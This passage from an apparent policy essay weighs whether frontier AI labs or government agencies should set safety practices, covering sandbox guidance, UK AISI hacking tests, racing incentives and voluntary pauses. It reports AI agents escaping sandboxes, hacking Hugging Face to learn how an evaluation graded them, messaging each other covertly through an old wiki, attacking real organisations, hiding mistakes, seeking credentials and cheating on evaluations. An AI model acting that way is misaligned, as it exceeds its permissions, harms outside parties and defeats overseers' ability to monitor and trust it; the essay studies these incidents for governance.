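In October 2026, NIST (through CAISSI), NSA and CISA published ten practices that can be used to check this account. Johnson called them the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes, the isolated environments in which labs test models. According to Hale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), they apply especially to models not yet released and models with reduced safeguards.

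The agencies were responding to the summer's escapes. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) also describes agents that used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions on doing so.

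Much of the advice would have applied directly to these cases. The agencies recommend that labs give an agent access only to what its task requires, and limit its network connections to an approved list where possible. Any connection it needs should pass through a gateway that the lab monitors. Labs should look for places where agents could leave messages for one another or copy a model's weights. They should also be able to stop an agent quickly, and strengthen its containment before restarting it. The agencies also recommend preserving evidence and telling affected parties, the government and the public what happened.

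The agencies were partly spreading practices that leading labs already followed on outside testing and public disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI used outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research, although critics told them to work with more established security firms. OpenAI had also published a set of incidents in September. *Last Week in AI #345* (Last Week in AI, 2026) counted nine. *AI Governance Weekly* (AI Governance Institute, 2026) counted six, including cases in which models hid mistakes or sought credentials, and reported that OpenAI had committed to a formal reporting framework.

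Their advice on network access was hardly new either. Limiting a program's access to what it needs is an old principle of computer security, and the agencies linked many of their recommendations to existing NIST standards. The advice was still useful if, as the experts said, labs had not applied such controls well enough. This suggests that guidance can be worth having without original research.

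The agencies also defined a loss-of-control incident broadly enough to cover an agent that makes a payment or moves physical equipment without permission, as well as one that hacks into a system. They defined a near-miss as a case where no such incident happened but one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. Labs should agree in advance on how to score the severity of both, rehearse their response, and give outsiders a way to report that an agent has attacked them. Shared definitions make labs' reports comparable, and near-misses can expose a weakness before it causes harm.

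A report to the government lowers the risk only if officials act on it, such as by warning other labs about the same flaw. Healey (2026) argues more generally in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie cyber incident reporting to public policy purposes. Without a clear purpose, reporting could become like Alice's paperwork on a smaller scale.

Some of the practices could do harm if labs apply them badly. The agencies want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to be told about the risks before they decide. That makes sense for a restart, but if engineers concluded that they needed an executive's permission to stop an agent, it could keep attacking someone's network for hours while they waited. This would be a misreading, because the agencies also recommend mechanisms for stopping agents rapidly, but labs should still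 state in writing that engineers don't need an executive's permission to stop an agent.

Another recommendation has a drawback even when labs apply it correctly. Labs are advised to use AI systems to attack their own controls only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. The reason is clear after the summer's escapes, but an AI attacker may find holes that people miss, and a lab that relies on people alone near its most sensitive systems may leave those holes for a misbehaving agent to find. The agencies list this problem as an area for future work. Tight limits on network access have a similar drawback, because a lab that never gives an agent internet access learns less about what the agent would do online.

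The danger of lock-in looks small. The agencies wrote that they expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details, and NIST has listed an update to its broader incident-response guidelines as future work. Labs also get no safe harbour for following the ten practices. But if California designated the reporting practices under SB 53, labs that followed them would meet the state's reporting duty and have less reason to report anything more.

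A more serious concern is that the guidance could give false assurance. The practices deal with agents that act without instructions, so a lab could follow all ten and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The NSA (2026) "strongly" encouraged all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices, and a lab could truthfully advertise that it had adopted them.

The opposite problem is that a careless lab may do nothing at all. The agencies can't make it adopt any of the practices, and its rivals get no protection from being undercut. Outside pressure may partly make up for this. The signatories of the September accord have agreed to hire auditors, who will need a standard to measure the companies against. The ten practices are an obvious candidate, but a lab outside the accord could still ignore them.

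## Whether labs know more than agencies

The ten federal practices drew mostly on ordinary computer security, so officials could write them without understanding frontier models better than the labs do. Guidance on harder subjects, such as testing a model for biological risk, takes more specialised knowledge. The objection to agency guidance assumes that only labs have that knowledge.

Many supporters of regulation accept part of this. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI wrote that labs have deep technical expertise, but it opposed letting developers set safety standards alone. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also wrote that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and defended having labs design the precautions and public bodies check them. But whether to release a model also depends on things that a lab's engineers are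 not especially well placed to know, such as what a terrorist group is trying to build.

### What a model can do

Labs clearly start out knowing more than agencies about what their own models can do. Their staff follow a model through training, test it before anyone else sees it and know what they plan to train next. After release, they can see how people use it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) listed training methods, upcoming training runs and usage statistics among the things developers should report to governments. They warned that regulators without such information have often been caught off guard, and noted that early drafts of the EU AI Act did not address foundation models.

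Officials can learn a good deal once a lab gives them the model. UK AISI's hardest test of hacking ability is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Designers planted a weak path for models to find in earlier test networks, but not in Zero Energy, which followed many of the practices that security experts recommend to real companies.

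AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy test network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra did so 11 times and GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 of computing, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its test networks before.

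The conditions favoured the models, because the testers had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. OpenAI also learned little about its overall risk rating from the result, because it had already rated both models Critical in cybersecurity. UK AISI said its findings supported that rating. This is evidence that officials can check a lab's judgment, but not that they knew better than the lab. Such a check would matter more if a lab claimed that a model fell below a threshold, since the lab could then avoid expensive safeguards.

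The officials were also surprised. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Private companies also do outside testing. One of them, Irregular, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39 percent of Irregular's "Hard" hacking challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

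Official testers can also make dangerous mistakes. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that some AI agents had attacked real people and organisations during one of its tests. AISI reported that the test compared two simulated networks and involved seven models and 122 runs. The testers had given the agents internet access so they would have the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to go beyond their task. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most testing around the end of September, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and rethinking how it designs tests.

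Several labs made much the same mistake that summer, so expertise in testing models did not protect the government's own specialists from it. AISI did learn something from the accident when it investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). In separate simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models.

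### How the safeguards work

A lab's engineers know how they built a safeguard, what they have already tried and which fixes would make the product unusable. An official who wanted to recommend a better safeguard would usually have to ask them. But the engineers may be poorly placed to find out whether the safeguard can be beaten, because they have already defended against the attacks they thought of.

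In late 2024, the British and American institutes began testing models together before release, first an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. In 2025 they also worked with both companies to test and strengthen safeguards. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the companies took part voluntarily and gave the testers deep access to their systems. This access helps testers find weaknesses in a limited time, though an ordinary attacker would not have had it.

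Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI had found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. The labs had probably missed many of these, since they had good reason to fix any they knew about. The count does not measure how serious the flaws were or how many others the labs had found themselves. In February 2026, UK AISI also introduced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. The method worked against the best-defended systems. Also in 2026, outside reviewers found gaps in one lab's internal monitoring.

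A lab can know more about its safeguards than anyone else and still be wrong about whether they work. This is a good reason to let outsiders test the safeguards by attacking them, but a weaker one for having outsiders design them.

### What attackers and foreign states are doing

Governments have an advantage over labs in their knowledge of security threats. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists US government capabilities that "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in defending against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The head of MI5, Britain's security service, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

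What agencies know about attackers can change which precautions are worth taking. Suppose a model is good at explaining one step in growing a dangerous virus. If terrorist groups can already do that step but keep failing at the next one, the lab should worry more about the next one. An intelligence service may know where such groups are stuck, whereas a biologist at the lab can only guess. Labs get some evidence from what people ask their models to do, but each lab sees only its own users' requests.

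Secrecy makes this advantage hard to use in published guidance. If an agency wrote that a step deserved special protection because a certain group was struggling with it, that group could read the guidance too. Officials can use the information more safely by building it into a test and telling the lab whether the model passed. In 2024, AISI listed the ability to draw on such national security information among the benefits of testing by state bodies.

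But an agency that advises labs may not have the intelligence itself. OpenAI asked policymakers to direct national security departments to provide staff and data to CAISSI (then called CAISI) "immediately", which suggests the centre could not already count on getting them.

### What is happening across all the labs

A lab knows its own unreleased models and can buy access to its rivals' products, but it usually can't examine a rival's unreleased model or switch off that model's safeguards. A government tester can do both if the labs agree. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in the two years to the end of 2025.

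Such comparisons can show whether a new danger comes from one company's methods or from progress in general. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16, AISI reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to finish. UK AISI saw this as part of a broader trend in which models get better at hacking as they become better programmers and more autonomous, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, other labs should expect their models to become dangerous in this way even if nobody trains them to hack. Anthropic would have found this harder to establish from its own model alone.

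UK AISI also tracks how quickly the danger is growing by estimating the length of hacking task (in human working time) that models can complete reliably. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to nearly sixfold. The institute underestimated the pace of progress even though it could see the whole field, so guidance based on its forecasts could have been out of date within months.

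In 2026, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI had put the gap at 6 to 10 months in tests the year before. A lab that restricts a dangerous ability may therefore give defenders only a few months before a similar ability is freely available. The lab should plan its use of those months accordingly, for example by helping software companies fix security flaws in their products.

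UK AISI depends on the labs' cooperation to test their models because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to demand access. In September 2026, the White House asked American labs to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. Zero Energy has so far tested only OpenAI's models, so its results don't yet show how other companies' latest models compare.

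### How much risk is acceptable

Suppose that delaying a model by six months would cut its chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, but would also delay a useful medicine by six months. A lab's engineers may be the best people to estimate those chances, but they can't use that expertise to determine whether the extra safety is worth the delay. That depends on how much weight to give the people a catastrophe might harm and the patients who would have to wait for the medicine.

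The House of Commons committee concluded that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". OpenAI similarly did not think any one lab or company should decide how fast AI advances. The argument for both positions is that a catastrophe would mostly harm people who have no say in what a lab does, while voters can at least remove a government whose choices they reject.

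This gives governments the better claim to set the limit, but they may not set a sensible one. Officials may tolerate too much danger because they want economic growth, or too little because the public would blame them for a disaster but not for a delayed medicine. Governments have also been slow to set one. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and the first was the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. Until someone fills that gap, the thresholds in the labs' own safety frameworks will continue to serve as the limit.

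OpenAI's proposal also leaves some of this power with labs. It would eventually require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before public release, but CAISSI could only recommend changes. The lab would still decide whether to accept the risk and release the model, and it could release without penalty if the evaluation ran late. It would have to publish the findings and its response, so the public would know more about the risk.

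### How often experts disagree

The claim that labs know best is strongest if their specialists broadly agree on what works. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) offer some evidence in *TASTE*. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare proposals for safety research and used the answers to create a test for AI models. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, and a model scores a point for each pair in which it picks the proposal the researchers preferred.

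To make the preferences as consistent as possible, the team had researchers discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and kept only the judgments in which they reported strong confidence. Even so, it estimated that experienced human researchers would favour the proposal that the test marks as better in only 77 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Disagreement was probably greater among the judgments that the team left out.

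Baig and colleagues built their test because automating safety research will require models that can evaluate ideas whose merit is hard to verify. Anthropic's Fable 5 model scored 60 percent on it, so a lab or agency could not have relied on that model to settle the matter.

The study is limited as evidence about precautions because the researchers were judging proposed experiments, not whether a finished safeguard is good enough. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* also doubted that the participants had enough resources to form a considered opinion, and with more time they might have agreed more. But agreement would not prove them right, since the test measures which proposal researchers prefer rather than which one would have worked.

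The result gives agencies a reason not to name one method as the best. Even if an agency hired excellent staff, other excellent researchers would often disagree with them, and a rule would bind everyone to one side's opinion. This supports Anthropic's 2024 view that good practice was unsettled, but it also weakens the conclusion that labs should therefore decide alone. A lab's choice of method may depend on which researchers it happened to hire, and its managers may hear little from people who would have chosen differently. Outside advice is more useful when competent people disagree, provided the lab can still reject it.

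### Why disclosure is only a partial cure

If labs know things that officials don't, an obvious remedy is to require the labs to disclose them. This works well when secrecy is the only obstacle. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its owner treats the method as a trade secret, but the program is a fairly simple statistical model that anyone with statistical training could assess if the owner revealed how it works.

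Safety evidence about a frontier model is harder to judge. Suppose a lab reports that its model refused 998 of 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon. To interpret this result, an official needs to know how skilled the people making the requests were, whether they could keep trying after a refusal, and how much the two answers the model gave would help an attacker. Tests of what a model can do are also hard to interpret. UK AISI has found that an agent's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power, so the same model can look safe or dangerous depending on how much they allow.

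Kolt and colleagues therefore argued that a government body receiving such reports needs the technical competence to draw its own conclusions, the ability to keep the information secure, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. They expected this to take significant time and talent. Outside specialists could help in the meantime, and cybersecurity reports could go to a cybersecurity agency and biological ones to biosecurity specialists. In the case of the 1,000 requests, an experienced virologist with no background in AI might be the best judge of the two answers that got through.

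Labs also don't know some of what an official would want to know. Recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret whether a lab or an agency ran the test. A lab could give an official every document it has without making the official any surer of how the model will behave after release. Because the lab would be unsure too, its greater knowledge of the system would be a poor reason to trust its decision.

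Rost found a broader pattern in six oversight arrangements, from COMPAS to the labs' voluntary commitments, in which disclosure helped most with simple systems and lost its effect as the systems became more capable than the people overseeing them. Rost rated all six alone and presents the pattern as a hypothesis. The most capable systems in the sample were also overseen by some of the newest and weakest institutions, so better institutions might improve oversight even if the models remained hard to understand.

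### UK AISI's decision to advise

In October 2026, UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently needed. Three weeks earlier, the Prime Minister had committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. AISI explained that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers were appearing earlier, while labs were still developing their models.

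The institute drew on three years of testing and on work with developers and other technical bodies, including CAISSI. It wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort. The resulting practices could later inform formal technical standards.

This approach suits what each side knows. UK AISI has seen how models from many companies behave under attack, but labs know more about what happens during development, where the institute thought new risks were emerging. If it had written detailed requirements for that stage by itself, it would have been working where it knew least. Developers can tell it which ideas are impractical before they become standards. The institute also had little choice, since it could not have forced a lab to comply.

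The drawback is that a lab that thinks a safeguard is strong enough can release the model even if UK AISI looks at the same evidence and concludes that the safeguard is too weak. The House of Commons committee warned in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action in such a case. The lab may be right, but unlike the institute, it stands to earn money from the release.

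## Whether a lab's own interest is enough

A lab that earns money from a release also has a great deal to lose if the release ends in disaster. Supporters of self-direction expect the fear of ruin to make a lab careful without an official telling it to be. That fear does give the lab a reason to take care, but it reflects only the part of the damage that would fall on the lab.

### What a lab stands to lose

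A catastrophe could cost a lab's owners the whole value of their company through lawsuits, lost customers or a government order to close. Even if the company survived, the public might no longer be willing to let it operate. A pandemic could also kill some of the lab's staff and their families.

These losses cannot exceed what the company is worth, but the harm to society can be far greater. Suppose that a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $10 billion, so a precaution that removes the risk is worth buying at any price below that. For a company worth $400 billion, the expected loss is at most $4 billion. If it cares only about money, it will skip any precaution priced between $4 billion and $10 billion, even if it knows the exact risk.

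The figures are invented, and a more valuable company would have more to lose. A company worth $1 trillion would have reason to buy the $7 billion precaution. But if the harm were $10 trillion, roughly what the COVID-19 pandemic cost the world economy, society's expected loss would be $100 billion, and the company's own would be only a tenth of that.

A lab may have more to fear from a smaller accident than society does. If an accident that did $10 billion of damage led a government to close a company worth $400 billion, the owners would lose 40 times as much as the victims. Labs therefore have strong reasons to prevent an embarrassing hack that outsiders can trace to them, but their incentives to prevent the largest disasters are too weak.

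The risk to employees' own lives gives a lab less reason to be careful than it might seem to. If a pandemic killed one person in 1,000 worldwide, about 8 million people would die, and a lab with 5,000 employees would expect to lose five of them. A disaster that killed everyone would kill the staff too, which is probably the best reason to trust them with the worst cases. But an employee who thinks a rival will soon build the same model gains little safety by holding back.

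### Developers that cannot pay

A developer is judgment-proof when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that liability gives such a party too little reason to take care or to buy insurance, which would mostly cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

Any company is judgment-proof against a large enough catastrophe, but it takes less damage to exceed what a small company can pay. For a start-up worth $5 billion, the 1 percent risk is an expected loss of at most $50 million. It has one-eightieth as much to lose as the $400 billion company, although its model could do just as much damage.

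Legislators could respond by making insurance compulsory. If the law required the $400 billion company to carry $100 billion of cover, a catastrophe would cost the insurer $100 billion and the owners their $400 billion, so their combined expected loss would be $5 billion. If the premium fell whenever the company became safer, the company would buy any precaution costing up to $5 billion. It would still not buy precautions costing between $5 billion and $10 billion. Giving it a reason to buy those too would take $600 billion of cover, which no insurer could provide.

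To set the premium, the insurer would also have to judge how safe the lab was, with no past catastrophes to learn from. It would probably list the precautions it wanted and charge more to labs that lacked them. That would be guidance from a private company, whose staff would have as little first-hand experience of building frontier models as an agency's.

Another reply is that some owners and staff care about more than money. In the $7 billion example, the company already counts $4 billion of the expected harm as its own, so its owners would pay for the precaution if they gave the other $6 billion only half as much weight. Many people who work on AI say they chose their employer because of safety. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

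A lab's goodwill depends on who runs it, and a lab that spends $3 billion more than its rivals on safety has $3 billion less for computing power. A legal duty applies whoever runs the company, and it applies to rivals too. If the duty is enforced before any harm occurs, the company can still pay the fine.

### How a race wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models competitive pressure as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (enough to rule out disaster). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a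 disaster.

A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. Its worth to the losers depends on a number that the three authors call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 values it no more than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values a safe win by the other half as much as its own. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the rival can overtake by choosing just under 0.5, which gives it almost a 50 percent chance of the full prize, for an expected value of almost 0.5. Letting the leader win would give the rival an 80 percent chance of an outcome worth half as much, for an expected value of 0.4, so the rival cuts its precautions and overtakes.

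The leader can foresee this. If it chooses a safety level of 0.6, its rival would have to drop below 0.3 to win. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 to the rival, so the rival gains nothing by overtaking. A level of 0.6 is therefore the safest choice that keeps the leader in front. The chance of disaster is then 40 percent, even though both teams understand the danger and neither wants a disaster.

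In this two-team case, the leader's highest sustainable safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If the lead stays at 0.3 but the enmity falls to 0.3, the leader can take full precautions. More teams can also make the race more dangerous, especially when skill matters less than willingness to take risks.

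Knowing capabilities makes disaster more likely. Suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that enmity is at its maximum. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half. If both know both capabilities, the average chance is two thirds, because teams that know they are nearly level drop almost all their precautions. This weakens the case that openness will make labs more careful, but only for openness about capabilities. Proof that a rival is taking precautions could make restraint easier.

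According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic made a similar argument about its own position in June 2026, saying that a pause by one lab would mainly change who leads the field. It thought a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. It warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever quietly continued could take the lead.

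The model has one race with one prize, whereas real labs release many models and can lose customers after an accident. It also leaves out that safety can attract recruits. Amodei described a "Race to the Top", in which a lab shows that a responsible practice is possible and its rivals copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he wrote that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

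There is some evidence of a race to the top among labs. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. Such a race should work best, though, for precautions that outsiders can see. A job candidate can easily see whether a lab has published a policy but can hardly tell whether its monitoring catches a misbehaving agent.

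Amodei also acknowledged that his strategy works better for a lab in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. By September 2026 he had concluded that labs had to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom, and that some of the coordination needed to slow down would require government support.

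### The legal limits on slowing down together

Even if every lab would accept a slowdown that applied to all of them, American antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree on one. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that jointly decide to improve their products more slowly are giving customers less than competition would.

A good motive is not a reliable defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose ethics code stopped members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings, but the Court held that they could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Competitors can often set safety standards together, but an agreement between labs on the pace of development is closer to the engineers' ban.

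In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between labs, or at least allow them, with a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that labs did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting.

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paid subscribers nationwide. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed on September 12 to slow down, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals Amodei had made that day. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. A court could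 well decide that public replies to an essay are not an agreement, but the suit gives every lab's lawyers a reason to discourage further discussions between labs.

The plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, also said AI would escape human control if private agreements between profit-seeking companies governed its safety. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object if a lab decides by itself to slow down. Their reading of the law therefore allows this, but they also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

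Labs can avoid the legal risk of agreeing with one another if a government decides for them. A company that obeys a public rule has not made an agreement with its rivals, and the plaintiffs accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation. Government advice is less useful here, because labs would face the legal risk again if they asked one another to promise to follow it.

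### Restraint that nobody ordered

Labs have nevertheless held back models several times without being ordered to. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because it could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access first so they could repair their own systems.

Anthropic's written policy did not call for this. Williams and Freund note that the version adopted two months earlier had dropped references to cyber operations, perhaps because Anthropic had come to think such operations unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The company's managers noticed a danger that their policy no longer covered and acted on it within weeks. An agency enforcing the written policy would have had no grounds to intervene. The case is good evidence that self-direction is flexible, although Anthropic's specialists had also just removed cyber operations from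 the policy, and these turned out to be the next risk that mattered.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

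The companies gave up some scientific credit, at least for a while, and two fierce competitors handled a dangerous discovery in the same way. But silence also served their own interests. Labs rely on encryption to protect their models and customers' data, and whoever published an attack would have taken the blame for every theft that followed. Neither company had to give up a product or let a rival get ahead.

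Other decisions required greater sacrifices. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI had already disclosed a pause of its own. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026), Anthropic moved staff to security work and let each team return only when it had met set criteria. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 percent. That is a large overhead for a company whose main constraint is computing power.

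Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei committed to this in September without waiting for other labs. The arrangement addresses a weakness in the racing model, where no team can be sure what precautions the others are taking.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. This is the most expensive voluntary step so far, since general release is how a lab reaches most of its customers. However, Anthropic did not stop developing models, and Amodei wrote in the same month that pausing development was neither feasible nor desirable. A lab that stops selling its best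 model can still use it to build the next one. Anthropic therefore loses revenue but need not lose its lead, so the pause is weaker evidence than a halt in development would be that a lab would fall behind for safety.

These examples probably make labs look more careful than they are, because a lab has much more reason to announce holding something back than rejecting a delay its own researchers wanted. Most of the known cases also concern hacking, so they are weaker evidence about biological weapons, where a lab gets much less feedback.

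### Promises that depend on rivals

Some labs weakened their promises even while they were showing restraint in practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still listed as current on December 2, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

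Anthropic's explanation is that labs are racing each other. If one lab paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If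 a single competitor adopts a much better precaution at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

The leader in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model behaves in much the same way, taking as much care as its lead allows. None of these promises requires Anthropic to stop in a close race with a careless rival. The policy allows the company to pause in other circumstances, as it did with releases in November, but the company alone decides whether to do so.

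Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it looked because the policy had an escape clause from the start. Williams and Freund note that the first version, in 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless developer. The second version extended this to any case in which another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred that it admit this rather than leave in place a promise it would break. They still worried that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer mean breaking a public promise and damaging its reputation.

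Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other labs do. It also began to publish reports on the overall risk from its models. But it moved protection of model weights against theft by hostile states from the list of commitments to the list of recommendations.

The company's second reason for the change also applies to agencies. When a danger threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause, the lab has an incentive to conclude that its model has not reached the threshold. Under self-direction, the lab that runs the test also has to pay for the safeguards or pause if its model reaches the threshold. An official threshold would create the same temptation unless someone outside the lab checked the test.

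OpenAI has an escape clause too. When it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

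OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026, and its published views have since become stricter. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Safety policies can therefore tighten as well as loosen. Both changes followed events inside the industry, and a competitor's next release could reverse either of them.

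### Accidents and the doubts of staff

The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident is evidence that a lab's fear of disaster is not always enough to make it keep control of its own models during tests. OpenAI knew more about its agents than anyone else and had plenty to lose from an attack on another company, but the attack still happened. Other labs' models also broke into real systems that summer.

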